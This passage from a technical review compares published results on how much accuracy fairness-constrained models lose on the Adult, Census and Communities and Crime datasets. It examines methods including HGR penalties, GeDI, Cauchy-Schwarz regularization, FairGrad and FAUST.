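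Some of the excess may come from the HGR estimators, which can also overfit. With only about 400 held-out communities, some of the correlation they measure will be due to chance, and a more flexible estimator will pick up more of it. So the adversarial penalty's held-out HGR of 0.46 doesn't prove that its predictions were less fair than those of the other two.

Results from Grari and colleagues show that different estimators can give very different HGR values. They trained networks on Communities and Crime with the adversarial penalty, then measured HGR on the test communities using the adversarial networks, kernel density estimation, and the Randomized Dependence Coefficient, which transforms both variables with random functions and finds the highest correlation between the results.

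| Estimator | Unconstrained network | Constrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial networks | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| Kernel density estimation | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Randomized Dependence Coefficient | 0.73 | 0.17 |

The constrained network would easily meet a limit of 0.3 according to two of these estimators but miss it according to the third. On the census data, which had about 15,000 test tracts, the three estimates for the constrained network differed by at most 0.015. The small number of communities may therefore explain much of the disagreement.

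### Is one penalty better than the others?

Giuliani and Lombardi used the same estimator to train each network and to measure its HGR. They acknowledge that this rules out a direct comparison of fairness between the penalties. They write that they report all three measures, and that the one-variable penalty leads to slightly more unfairness when measured with the two-variable estimator. But the results table gives only the matching measure for each network, so readers can't check the size of that difference.

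The differences in accuracy are too small to favor any penalty. Giuliani and Lombardi write that the adversarial penalty often does a bit worse. On held-out data, however, it had the highest R squared on Communities and Crime and tied for the highest AUC on Adult. Its R squared on Census was the lowest by 0.01 to 0.03, but the standard deviation was 0.04.

Giuliani also argues that the two-variable penalty is the most stable because its HGR values have the lowest standard deviations, but his results don't support this. In six comparisons, covering training and held-out data for each of the three datasets, the two-variable penalty ties for the lowest standard deviation once and never has the lowest on its own.

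Compared with unconstrained training, the one-variable penalty added 6 or 7 seconds to training time, the two-variable penalty 33 to 42 seconds, and the adversarial penalty 54 to 58 seconds. The added time varied little between datasets, probably because every training step computes HGR on roughly 2,000 rows. The one-variable penalty added about a sixth as much time as the two-variable one. The difference is much larger for a single estimate. It probably shrinks during training because reusing earlier coefficients speeds up the two-variable estimates.

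The absolute times are less certain because the paper and the thesis report exactly the same times but name different machines, a dual-core Intel laptop in the paper and a much newer Apple M3 Pro in the thesis.

### Did the predictions become fairer by another measure?

A network can satisfy an HGR penalty without becoming independent of the protected attribute. Giuliani warns that the network may shift the dependence into a form that the estimator can't detect. For this reason, he used fifth-degree polynomials in training, even though lower degrees were enough to measure the relationships in the data.

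He also checked the results with a different measure. For each dataset, he chose a yes-no attribute that was closely related to the protected one and measured the gap between the two groups' average predictions. The penalties never limited this gap directly. These are the held-out results:

| Dataset | Yes-no attribute | Gap, unconstrained | Gap, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | above-average unemployment | 0.19 | 0.10–0.11 |
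| Communities and Crime | race | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Adult | never married | 0.29 | 0.23 |

The gap shrank in every case, which Giuliani takes as support for using HGR as a fairness measure. The evidence is weaker on the census table, because a less accurate model also tends to make less varied predictions. Since HGR ignores scale, the network can choose whatever scale gives the lowest squared error. At that scale,

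variance of predictions = R² × variance of target

When R squared falls from 0.69 to 0.20, the standard deviation of the predictions falls by about 46%. Shrinking all the unconstrained predictions by that much would reduce the gap from 0.19 to 0.10, which would account for the entire improvement. The predictions' correlation with unemployment probably barely changed, even though their dependence on income fell sharply.

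The result for Communities and Crime is more convincing. In training, R squared fell from 1.00 to 0.74. If the predictions had only become less varied, the gap would have fallen from 0.26 to 0.22. It fell to 0.10, so the constraint did weaken the relationship between the predictions and race, as we would expect when the protected attribute is the share of white residents.

### Scores and decisions on Adult

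For Adult, the AUC comes from the network's predicted probabilities, but Giuliani measures HGR after training on the rounded predictions. During training, the penalty limits the HGR of the probabilities because gradient descent can't work with rounded predictions.

Rounding can only remove information about age, so the full HGR of the probabilities is at least as high as that of the yes-no predictions. A model with an AUC of 0.88 and an HGR of 0.20 for its yes-no predictions could therefore show a stronger dependence on age if someone used its probabilities to rank people or chose a different cut-off.

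### One limit and one kind of model

Giuliani and Lombardi tested only one limit on each dataset, so their results don't give a trade-off curve. We can't tell whether R squared on the census table fell steadily as HGR came down or stayed high until HGR was close to 0.4. If it stayed high, a slightly looser limit would have avoided most of the loss. Without an HGR value for the unconstrained network, we also can't calculate the average loss of R squared for each 0.1 reduction in HGR.

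The test also didn't include a linear model. This matters most on Communities and Crime, where the unconstrained network fitted its training data perfectly but reached an R squared of only 0.52 on held-out communities. A linear model has far fewer weights and might have overfitted less, so it could have had a higher R squared without the constraint or stayed closer to the HGR limit with it.

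## How much accuracy do constrained models lose on Adult?

Reported accuracy losses on Adult range from zero to about eight points. The models differ in which attribute they protect, which definition of fairness they use, and how close they come to meeting it. Researchers have most often studied demographic parity between men and women, and recent neural networks lose two to four points under that constraint.

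### Sex and demographic parity

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, trained networks with three hidden layers on the 45,222 complete rows, using ten random splits. They compared an unconstrained network with networks trained under five penalties, which measure dependence on sex in different ways:

- The parity penalty is the difference between the average predictions for men and women.
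- Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the values that the network computes for men and women before its final prediction.
- The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures dependence between predictions and sex, including forms that a correlation would miss.
- Prejudice Remover uses mutual information, which is how much a prediction reveals about a person's sex.
- The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty, which the paper introduces, compares the full distributions of predictions for men and women.

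If p and q are those two distributions, the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty is

−log[(∫pq)² / (∫p² × ∫q²)]

The penalty is zero when the distributions are identical. Suppose there are only two possible scores, low and high, and 30% of men and 10% of women get the high one. Then ∫pq becomes 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, the other two integrals become 0.58 and 0.82, and the penalty is 0.088.

These are the results on held-out data:

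| Penalty | Accuracy | AUC | Gap in positive predictions | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 0.908 | 16.5 points | 8.4 points |
| Parity | 82.4% | 0.869 | 1.3 | 20.2 |
| MMD | 81.9% | 0.853 | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| HSIC | 82.9% | 0.873 | 2.7 | 18.5 |
| Prejudice Remover | 81.8% | 0.854 | 0.7 | 12.5 |
| Cauchy-Schwarz | 83.3% | 0.902 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

The five penalties removed 84% to 96% of the gap in positive predictions and lowered accuracy by 2.3 to 3.8 points. Always predicting "no" is right for 75.2% of these rows, so the networks lost 22% to 37% of their accuracy gain over that baseline. Randomly changing enough predictions to "no" to reduce the gap by the same amount would have lost 84% to 96% of that gain. The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty lowered AUC by less than 0.01, while the others lowered it by 0.04 to 0.06.

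### Why four penalties made equal opportunity worse

Four of the five penalties increased the gap in true positive rates. This measure appears at one point in the paper's appendix as the equalized odds gap, but its formula covers only true positive rates, so it measures equal opportunity.

The increase makes sense given the base rates. If a model gives positive predictions to 15% of men and 15% of women, it can find at most half of the 30% of men with high incomes, but it could find all of the 11% of women with high incomes. The unconstrained network probably had a higher true positive rate for men, and the penalties probably reversed the gap. We can't check this because the paper reports only the gap's size, not its direction.

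The Cauchy-Schwarz network has small gaps by both measures, which requires unequal false positive rates. Suppose the true positive rate is 60% for both sexes and the false positive rate for men is 5%. Then 21.7% of men get a positive prediction. Women's rate can be within 2.4 points of that only if about 14% of women without high incomes get a false positive. Such a model would be about 84% accurate, close to the reported figure, but it would clearly fail equalized odds.

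The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty's equal opportunity result also seems to depend on the cut-off. In a separate table, the average scores of men and women whose true label is positive differ by 15.3 points under this penalty and by 11.3 under the parity penalty. Liu and colleagues write that their penalty generally gives the best trade-off across the four measures in that table, but it leads on only two of them.

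Results varied widely by method in the paper's other comparisons. A penalty on HGR lowered accuracy to 80.1% and left a gap of 3.8 points in positive predictions. Adversarial training lowered accuracy to 81.6% and left the gap almost unchanged at 16.3 points, although it removed nearly the whole gap in the experiment by Han and colleagues described earlier.

### What researchers believed earlier

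Zafar and colleagues published their covariance method in 2017 and concluded that making a model fair often reduces accuracy only slightly. In 2018, Padala and Gujar presented FNNC as a way to make neural networks fair while keeping accuracy high. Researchers at the time often aimed for the 80% rule, which allows a larger gap between groups than most of the recent networks have.

Liu and colleagues also report the ratio of the two groups' positive rates, which averages between 81% and 98% for the five penalties. All five therefore pass the 80% rule on average, although the parity penalty, at 81% with a standard deviation of 9 points, probably fails it on some splits. The ratios are hard to reconcile with the gaps. For the Cauchy-Schwarz network, a ratio of 98% and a gap of 2.4 points would put the higher positive rate above 100%. Perhaps one measure is calculated from probabilities and the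 other from yes-no decisions.

The early conclusion still looks reasonable if a few points of accuracy count as a small loss, but less so given that those points are between a fifth and more than a third of what the model learned.

### Constrained logistic regression in 2026

*Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* reports a smaller loss, but its models are less fair. It uses logistic regression for cases where the researcher doesn't know anyone's sex. The method infers sex from age, relationship and marital status, removes the part of each feature that the inferred sex can predict, and penalizes the remaining dependence.

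| Model | Accuracy | Gap in positive predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 85.6% | 8.9 points |
| Constrained, using true sex | 84.5% | 5.8 |
| Constrained, using inferred sex | 83.7% | 5.8 |
| Features related to sex removed | 80.1% | 7.1 |

The paper says that its method brings the fairness gap "to near zero", an improvement of about 50%, but the table shows a reduction of 35%. The remaining gap is larger than the gap left by any of the five penalties in the Cauchy-Schwarz paper. The starting gap is about half as large as in that paper, so the two papers may measure it differently.

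The loss of 1.9 points with inferred sex is uncertain because accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.9 points over five splits. It may also partly reflect a change of model, since the paper doesn't specify the model type of the unconstrained baseline. In the last row, removing the related features lowered accuracy by 5.5 points and reduced the gap by less than the constraint did, which supports the earlier point about proxies.

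### Sex and definitions based on errors

Equal opportunity, equalized odds and accuracy parity all compare error rates across groups. Accuracy parity requires the model to be equally accurate for every group. Maheshwari and Perrot (2022) tested all three on Adult using FairGrad, a method that adjusts how much each group counts in the training loss. After every training step, FairGrad gives more weight to groups that the model currently treats worse and less to the others. Weights can become negative.

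Their fairness scores average the deviations of several groups from the overall rate, so the gaps below are two or four times the published scores. For equalized odds, the gap is the sum of the differences in true and false positive rates.

| Definition | Model | Accuracy, unconstrained | Accuracy, FairGrad | Gap before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy parity | linear | 84.6% | 81.2% | 11.4 → 1.9 points |
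| Accuracy parity | network | 84.4% | 80.5% | 11.5 → 0.7 |
| Equalized odds | linear | 84.6% | 82.8% | 18.1 → 2.0 |
| Equalized odds | network | 83.0% | 82.7% | 17.9 → 4.7 |
| Equal opportunity | linear | 84.6% | 83.5% | 10.5 → 2.1 |
| Equal opportunity | network | 83.8% | 83.7% | 9.7 → 2.1 |

For linear models, FairGrad lost 3.3 points of accuracy under accuracy parity, 1.8 under equalized odds and 1.0 under equal opportunity. FairBatch, which also reweights the groups during training, and a constrained method by Cotter and colleagues both lost no accuracy under equal opportunity and reduced the fairness gap to about 4 points.

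Enforcing equal opportunity on Adult loses little accuracy, partly because women with high incomes make up less than 4% of the rows. Raising their true positive rate by 10 points means correcting about 0.4% of all predictions, although it will also add some false positives.

Accuracy parity reduced accuracy more than any other fairness definition tested. The unconstrained linear model was wrong about 19.2% of men and 7.7% of women. With FairGrad, it was wrong about 19.4% of men and 17.5% of women. The gap narrowed because the predictions for women got worse. Maheshwari and Perrot point out that definitions that require strict equality can have this effect, which researchers call leveling down.

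A large loss can also mean that a method failed. One method, called Reduction, combines several models into one fair classifier. Under equalized odds, its linear version had an accuracy of 70.6%, below the 74.8% of a constant predictor, and its fairness gap was larger than the unconstrained model's. Reduction was run with default settings, so this result is weak evidence of how much accuracy a model must lose to satisfy equalized odds.

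Methods that achieve similar fairness can lose very different amounts of accuracy. Liu and colleagues tested a post-processing method for equal opportunity that reduced the gap in true positive rates to 2.1 points, the same as FairGrad, but lost 5.4 points of accuracy.

### Race

Liu and colleagues tested the same five penalties with race as the protected attribute, comparing Black and white people. The unconstrained network was 84.4% accurate, and its positive prediction rates for the two groups differed by 13.5 points.

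| Penalty | Accuracy | AUC | Gap in positive predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 0.902 | 13.5 points |
| Parity | 83.6% | 0.885 | 2.5 |
| MMD | 83.1% | 0.884 | 2.6 |
| HSIC | 85.0% | 0.909 | 7.9 |
| Prejudice Remover | 82.1% | 0.874 | 1.5 |
| Cauchy-Schwarz | 83.5% | 0.903 | 2.2 |

The change in accuracy ranges from a loss of 2.3 points to a gain of 0.6. The gain came from HSIC, which closed less than half of the gap. Unlike in the results for sex, every penalty also reduced the gap in true positive rates, from 9.3 points to between 0.4 and 3.3.

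These losses may be too low. The unconstrained network was 1.2 points less accurate here than in the experiment on sex. Both experiments used the same dataset and architecture, and changing the protected attribute should have little effect on a network with no fairness penalty. Measured against the higher baseline of 85.6%, the losses would be 0.7 to 3.5 points. For three of the five penalties, the change in accuracy that the paper reports is no more than the 1.2-point difference between the baselines.

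Kher, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, study how to choose among trained models that differ in accuracy and fairness. Their models for Adult, with race as the protected attribute, include logistic regressions and boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees. One logistic regression was 85.4% accurate with a gap of 9.2 points in positive predictions, and a fairer version was 85.1% accurate with a gap of 3.6 points. Boosted trees went from 87.5% accuracy and a gap of 9.5 points to 79.5% and a gap of 1.3 points. Logistic regression therefore lost 0.3 points of accuracy and boosted trees lost 8.0, but the boosted trees also ended up much closer to parity.

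Maheshwari and Perrot also protected sex and race together, which gives four groups. FairGrad's linear model then lost 3.8 points under accuracy parity, 2.8 under equalized odds and 0.9 under equal opportunity. The first two losses are larger than when they protected sex alone. The true positive rate of the worst-off group had been 16.9 points below the overall rate, and FairGrad reduced this gap to 6.8 points on average under equal opportunity. The standard deviation over five splits was 8.1 points, so some splits probably still had a large gap.

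### Age compared with sex

Giuliani and colleagues protected sex in one set of experiments and age in another, using the same three kinds of model in both. The table gives accuracy and GeDI on held-out data. GeDI is shown as a percentage of its value in the original labels, and the limit was 20%. For age, the table shows results for the version that limits GeDI as a whole.

| Model | Sex: accuracy | Sex: GeDI | Age: accuracy | Age: GeDI |
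|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, unconstrained | 85% | 94% | 85% | 376% |
| Random forest, Moving Targets | 84% | 72% | 79% | 57% |
| Boosting, unconstrained | 86% | 88% | 86% | 359% |
| Boosting, Moving Targets | 85% | 34% | 83% | 90% |
| Neural network, unconstrained | 83% | 103% | 83% | 412% |
| Neural network, Moving Targets | 83% | 17% | 78% | 63% |
| Neural network, penalty | 84% | 17% | 83% | 93% |

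For sex, only the neural networks met the limit. GeDI is then the gap in average predictions between men and women, so 17% of its original value is about 3.3 points. The networks reached this without losing accuracy, and the one trained with a penalty gained a point. The unconstrained network had overfitted, with 89% accuracy in training and 83% on held-out data, and the penalty seems to have reduced this. The network trained with the penalty was two points less accurate than the best unconstrained model, boosting, which had 86% accuracy. This loss is close to the one under the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty.

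Every model missed the limit for age. The forest still lost 6 points of accuracy, boosting lost 3, and the network trained with Moving Targets lost 5. A second version of the constraint allowed a weak linear relationship with age but no curved one. Under it, the forest lost 7 points and boosting lost 6, and both again missed the limit.

By contrast, the penalty cut the network's dependence on age, as measured by GeDI, from 412% to 93% with no measurable loss of accuracy. Moving Targets cut it further, to 63%, but lost 5 points of accuracy, and its GeDI varied so much between folds that this further drop may not be real. The networks that Giuliani and Lombardi trained under an HGR limit on age also kept most of their AUC.

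### Do linear models lose less than non-linear ones?

In the *FairGrad* results, the neural network lost more accuracy than the linear model under accuracy parity (3.8 points against 3.3) but less under equalized odds (0.3 against 1.8) and equal opportunity (0.1 against 1.0).

The last two results understate the network's accuracy loss. For each method, Maheshwari and Perrot took all the trained models within three points of the best validation accuracy and chose the fairest. They applied this rule to the unconstrained models too, so those had already lost some accuracy in exchange for fairness. This is probably why the unconstrained network's accuracy is 84.4% in one comparison and 83.0% in another. Measured from 84.4%, FairGrad's network lost 1.7 points under equalized odds and 0.7 under equal opportunity, much like the linear model. The constrained models' accuracies support this, since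 the linear model and the network are within 0.7 points of each other under all three definitions.

Boosted trees start from a higher accuracy. In *CAFP* (2026), the boosted model XGBoost reached 86.9% without a fairness constraint, compared with 84.6% for logistic regression and 84.1% for a random forest. Kher and colleagues found a similar two-point advantage for boosting over logistic regression. Choosing a better model type can therefore affect accuracy about as much as adding a typical fairness constraint, and a boosted model that loses two points to the constraint may still be as accurate as an unconstrained linear one.

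### The range of losses

The table lists results separately if they differ in protected attribute, fairness definition or score. For *FairGrad*, it includes every method that cut the gap by about half or more, and groups linear models and networks together. A plus sign means the constrained model did better than the unconstrained one.

| Attribute | Definition | Score | Models | Loss | Fairness reached |
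|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | demographic parity | accuracy | networks, Liu and colleagues | 2.3 to 3.8 points | gap of 0.7 to 2.7 points |
| Sex | demographic parity | AUC | networks, Liu and colleagues | 0.01 to 0.06 | gap of 0.7 to 2.7 points |
| Sex | demographic parity | accuracy | *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* | 1.1 to 1.9 points | gap of 5.8 points |
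| Sex | GeDI, 20% limit | accuracy | three kinds of model, Giuliani and colleagues | +1 to 1 point | 17% to 72% |
| Sex | equal opportunity | accuracy | Maheshwari and Perrot | +0.3 to 1.0 points | gap of 2 to 4 points |
| Sex | equalized odds | accuracy | Maheshwari and Perrot | +0.8 to 4.1 points | summed gap of 2 to 9 points |
| Sex | accuracy parity | accuracy | Maheshwari and Perrot | 3.3 to 6.3 points | gap of 1 to 2 points |
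| Race | demographic parity | accuracy | networks, Liu and colleagues | +0.6 to 2.3 points | gap of 1.5 to 7.9 points |
| Race | demographic parity | AUC | networks, Liu and colleagues | +0.01 to 0.03 | gap of 1.5 to 7.9 points |
| Race | demographic parity | accuracy | logistic regression, Kher and colleagues | 0.3 points | gap of 3.6 points |
| Race | demographic parity | accuracy | boosted trees, Kher and colleagues | 8.0 points | gap of 1.3 points |
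| Age | GeDI, 20% limit | accuracy | three kinds of model, Giuliani and colleagues | 0 to 7 points | 51% to 113%, limit missed |

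## How much accuracy do constrained models lose on Communities and Crime?

Unconstrained models that predict the crime rate usually reach an R squared between 0.52 and 0.63 on held-out communities. Most constrained models lose between a seventh and two thirds of that. The studies set up the task differently, so the losses are hard to compare.

### Choices that change the task

Some researchers predict the crime rate, others predict a high-crime label, and Narasimhan and colleagues did both. Constraints can limit error rates only when the model predicts a label. Cotter and colleagues trained linear classifiers that were more accurate than always predicting "low crime", but the classifiers lost 20% to 36% of that gain when false positive rates were limited.

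Researchers also represent race differently. Giuliani and colleagues use a yes-no race attribute in one set of experiments and the percentage of Black residents in another. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (*Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, 2026) label each community white or non-white according to its largest racial group. Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (*Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, 2026) divide the communities by their share of Black residents into groups of 1,032 and 962. The groups are almost equal in size, so the dividing line must be close to the median, which is about 3%. A town that is 90% white and 5% Black would therefore fall in the group with the higher share of Black residents, but Generali Lince and colleagues would label it white.

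The last choice is how much information about race the model receives. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* removes the protected columns and some related ones from the inputs. Charpentier and colleagues' method requires a community's group to make a prediction. Generali Lince and colleagues tested both arrangements, and their models lost much less accuracy when given the group.

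### Two racial groups or a percentage

Giuliani and colleagues used the same three kinds of model as on Adult, with five-fold cross-validation and a limit of 20% of the GeDI in the labels. These are their results with race as a yes-no attribute, where GeDI is the gap between the two groups' average predicted crime rates:

| Model | R squared, training | R squared, held-out | GeDI, training | GeDI, held-out |
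|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, unconstrained | 0.95 | 0.63 | 100% | 102% |
| Random forest, Moving Targets | 0.66 | 0.52 | 24% | 28% |
| Boosting, unconstrained | 0.87 | 0.63 | 103% | 105% |
| Boosting, Moving Targets | 0.64 | 0.54 | 21% | 27% |
| Neural network, unconstrained | 0.99 | 0.58 | 99% | 97% |
| Neural network, Moving Targets | 0.89 | 0.49 | 20% | 32% |
| Neural network, penalty | 0.88 | 0.45 | 10% | 24% |

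The constrained models cut the gap on held-out communities by two thirds to three quarters, which brought it fairly close to the 20% limit. Their R squared fell by 0.09 to 0.13. The network trained with a penalty had the largest drop, but it also reduced the training gap to half of what the limit allowed. Its R squared would probably have fallen less if it had reduced the training gap only to the 20% limit.

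With the percentage of Black residents as the protected attribute, the losses were larger. The table shows held-out results for the same two versions of the constraint as for age on Adult, the limit on GeDI as a whole and the one that forbids curved relationships:

| Model | R squared, overall limit | GeDI, overall limit | R squared, no curves | GeDI, no curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, Moving Targets | 0.46 | 69% | 0.36 | 64% |
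| Boosting, Moving Targets | 0.49 | 92% | 0.37 | 55% |
| Neural network, Moving Targets | 0.40 | 90% | 0.32 | 109% |
| Neural network, penalty | 0.45 | 98% | 0.43 | 92% |

R squared fell by 0.13 to 0.27, and every model missed the 20% limit by a wide margin. In training, the same models had a GeDI of 18% to 27%. The limit is stricter for a numerical attribute than for a yes-no one.

Forbidding curved relationships lowered R squared for every model, by 0.02 to 0.12. This seems to have made boosting's predictions fairer, as GeDI fell from 92% to 55%, but GeDI varied between folds by 24 to 44 points for the two boosting models. For the network trained with Moving Targets, GeDI rose.

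### What overfitting does with 2,000 communities

The unconstrained network was trained on only about 1,600 communities. It explains 99% of the variance in its training data but 58% in new data, which means much of what it learned was noise. Constraining a model also removes some of this noise, so the loss looks larger in training than it is. The random forest with the yes-no attribute lost 0.29 of R squared in training but only 0.11 on held-out communities, and the held-out loss is the one that matters to anyone who wants to use the model.

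The models missed the limit partly because they overfit, as in the test with an HGR limit, and partly because GeDI is hard to measure in a small sample. For a percentage, GeDI is the sum of the absolute values of five polynomial coefficients. Positive and negative errors in these coefficients can't cancel out, so noise tends to raise the total. The five powers of the percentage are also closely correlated, which makes each coefficient hard to estimate from about 400 held-out communities.

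This effect can be large. The unconstrained random forest had a GeDI of 170% in training, with a standard deviation of 8 points across folds, and 203% on held-out data, with a standard deviation of 59 points. Because this model had no constraint, the extra variation must come from the smaller sample and the model's errors on new communities. With the yes-no attribute, GeDI has only one coefficient, and the held-out values stayed much closer to the training values. The misses in the second table therefore probably exaggerate how unfair the constrained models were.

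### Matching whole distributions

Generali Lince and colleagues aim for full demographic parity, so that predicted crime rates have the same distribution in white and non-white communities. Their method, FAUST, adjusts the predictions of an existing model, in this case an ordinary linear regression.

If FAUST knows a community's group, it looks up the community's rank within that group. It then takes the predictions at that rank in both groups and averages them, weighting each group by its size. Suppose 80% of communities are white, and the prediction at the 90th percentile is 0.3 among white communities and 0.7 among the others. A community at the 90th percentile of either group then gets

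0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38

If FAUST doesn't know the group, it estimates the probability of each group from the community's other features and computes

Δ = P(white | features) / P(white) − P(non-white | features) / P(non-white)

In the example, a community with an 80% chance of being white has a Δ of 0, because its features add no information about its group beyond the overall shares. FAUST doesn't change its prediction. It matches communities that have a positive Δ with communities that have a negative one and gives both the same prediction. The prediction changes more for the community whose Δ is further from 0.

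The comparison included two earlier methods that also work when the group is unknown. FairReg, by Taturyan and colleagues, draws each prediction at random from a fixed grid, with probabilities set to achieve parity. FRAPPÉ trains a small neural network to add a correction to each prediction. A third alternative predicts each community's group and then applies the version of FAUST for known groups.

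The table shows averages over ten random splits, relative to the unconstrained regression. W2, the Wasserstein-2 distance, is the square root of the average squared difference between predictions of equal rank in the two groups. KS, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, is the largest difference between the two groups, across all cut-offs, in the share of predictions below the cut-off.

| Method | Squared error | W2 | KS |
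|---|---|---|---|
| FAUST, group known | 1.64 | 13% | 17% |
| FAUST, group unknown | 1.90 | 9% | 18% |
| FairReg | 2.00 | 17% | 16% |
| FRAPPÉ | 2.37 | 35% | 49% |
| Guessed group | 1.71 | 23% | 27% |

The error ratios are the same kind of measure as the price of fairness, which Berk and colleagues introduced in 2017 for linear and logistic regression. Full parity nearly doubles the error if the model isn't given the group. Using a guess of the group appears to raise the error less, but the resulting predictions are less fair. None of the methods brought either distance to zero. Part of the remaining distance must be sampling noise, since even two samples from the same distribution don't match exactly.

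We estimate that the unconstrained regression has an R squared of about 0.6. Under full parity, it falls to about 0.2 if the group is unknown and slightly above 0.3 if it is known. These estimates are based on the ratios in the table and on reported errors. Generali Lince and colleagues report an error of 0.055 for a constant prediction. In a separate comparison of base models, the errors under full parity were 0.045 for FAUST without the group and 0.043 for FairReg.

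By the same calculation, FRAPPÉ's error was about as large as that of a constant prediction, which would have been perfectly fair. Generali Lince and colleagues attribute FRAPPÉ's poor performance to unstable training under strict constraints. Neither FAUST nor FairReg was clearly better. FAUST had lower error in the table but higher error in the separate comparison, and it was fairer by W2 but not by KS.

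In the earlier test with an HGR limit, the unconstrained network had an R squared of 0.52. The linear regression reached about 0.6, so a simple linear model would have been a better baseline. Measured from 0.6, the constrained networks lost about 0.33 of R squared instead of 0.25.

Full parity causes the largest accuracy loss on the trade-off curve. When FAUST has access to group membership and penalizes W2, a looser constraint moves every prediction the same fraction of the way towards its fair value. If the original model is the best possible one, the added squared error grows with the square of that fraction. Halving the distance between the groups therefore adds a quarter as much error as removing it, and reducing it by 80% adds 64% as much.

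Generali Lince and colleagues also tried a penalty on total variation, which measures how much of the two distributions fails to overlap. Moving two predictions closer together doesn't reduce this penalty unless they become equal. The best way to reduce it is to make pairs that are already close equal and leave the rest unchanged, so the most extreme predictions stay as unequal as before. On this dataset, the W2 penalty gave better trade-offs even when total variation was the measure of fairness.

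### Ten demographic attributes at once

*Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* protects ten demographic columns together and aims for equal average predictions, not equal distributions of predictions. It uses five random splits, each with 1,200 communities for training, 397 for choosing among models and 397 for testing. It trains 32 models per method on each split.

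The paper's own methods, FBO and ITD, differ in how they use the second network's estimates of average predictions. FBO computes its training step from a formula that treats those estimates as fixed, while ITD also tracks how they would change in response to the step. Both learn to predict crime from 600 communities and reserve another 600 for estimating the averages, whereas the competing methods learn from all 1,200.

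The main numerical comparison is with GDP*, an adaptation of Jiang and colleagues' method that compresses the ten attributes into two. The score is the squared error plus a weight times DPVar, so lower is better. A negative number in the table means that FBO or ITD scored better than GDP*, and the number in brackets is how many of the five splits it scored better on.

| Weight on DPVar | FBO minus GDP* | ITD minus GDP* |
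|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.010 (2) | +0.011 (1) |
| 0.5 | −0.036 (4) | −0.023 (4) |
| 2 | −0.143 (5) | −0.124 (5) |
| 10 | −0.025 (4) | +0.641 (0) |

Crime rates are standardized here, so a difference of 0.01 in squared error is about 0.01 of R squared. With no weight on fairness, FBO and ITD were slightly less accurate than GDP*, perhaps because they were trained on half as many communities. At a weight of 2, FBO's error was lower by 0.020 and its DPVar by 0.062. ITD did badly at a weight of 10, probably because even its largest penalty was too weak.

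These numbers compare constrained methods with one another, so they don't show how much accuracy each lost relative to an unconstrained model. In the trade-off curves, FBO, ITD and a linear method based on HSIC had the lowest errors over most of the range. Penalizing the linear share of variance gave the lowest DPVar, but a much larger error.

The linear method is a ridge regression (a linear regression that discourages large weights) with an extra penalty on the squared covariances between its predictions and the ten attributes. This penalty is a version of HSIC that detects only linear dependence, but it allows an exact solution. Training all 32 models took a median of 0.58 seconds, compared with 9.4 for FBO and 46.6 for ITD. The linear method's success suggests that neural networks add little on this dataset, which isn't surprising with so few communities to learn from.

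### Parity at a few cut-offs or only in the tail

Another way to reduce the loss is to require parity only where decisions depend on the predictions. Charpentier and colleagues choose a few cut-offs and require the same share of each group's predictions to fall below each cut-off. This would suit, for example, a government that gives extra funding to communities with a predicted crime rate above 0.5.

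With a single cut-off, the method charges a group a fixed cost, λ, for each prediction at or below it. For each community, it then picks the value y that minimizes

π × (y − original prediction)² + λ × (1 if y is at or below the cut-off, otherwise 0)

where π is the group's share of all communities. Suppose π is 0.5, λ is 0.005 and the cut-off is 0.5. Moving a prediction of 0.42 to just above the cut-off costs 0.5 × 0.08² = 0.0032, which is less than λ, so the method moves it. Moving a prediction of 0.38 would cost 0.0072, so it stays where it is. For a group with too many predictions above the cut-off, λ is negative and predictions move down instead. All other predictions stay almost the same, which is why the method loses less accuracy than full parity.

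Charpentier and colleagues tested this on Communities and Crime with LightGBM, a program for training boosted trees. Their plots show smaller gaps between the groups near the chosen cut-offs and typically a smaller loss than under full parity. However, they measure the loss as the distance between the adjusted and original predictions, which doesn't directly show how much accuracy the model lost in predicting crime.

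They also prove that, on new data, violations of the constraint are at most on the order of

√(1/N) + K²/N

where N is the number of communities used to set λ and K is the number of values a prediction can take. For this dataset N is about 400, and their default for K is 201, so the second term is about 100. A violation can never exceed 1, so the guarantee says nothing here. They suggest setting K to the cube root of N, but that would allow only about seven different predicted crime rates.

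In *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*, Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri (2026) require predictions to have the same distribution across groups only above a threshold, such as among the communities with the highest predicted crime. They also fix the share of each group that may exceed the threshold. Their formula for the added error shows how much smaller it can be than under full demographic parity.

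Suppose two groups are the same size, with predictions spread evenly from 0 to 0.6 in one and from 0.2 to 0.8 in the other. Full parity moves every prediction by 0.1 and adds 0.01 to the squared error, which would lower R squared by about 0.18 on Communities and Crime. If we require parity only for the top fifth of each group, with a threshold of 0.58, the predictions in the top fifth still move by 0.1, and some predictions just below the second group's top fifth must also come down to 0.58. This adds 0.0023 to the squared error, less than a quarter of what full parity adds.

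### Do equal averages cost less than equal distributions?

Requiring equal averages can't add more error than requiring full parity, at least for the best possible model under each requirement, because two groups with the same distribution of predictions also have the same average. How much less error it adds depends on the shapes of the distributions. In the example above, the two groups' predictions are spread out in the same way, so equalizing the averages requires the same shift of 0.1 and adds the same error. If the second group's predictions ran from 0.2 to 1.0 instead, full parity would add 0.0233 to the squared error and equal averages would add 0.0225, which is only 4% less.

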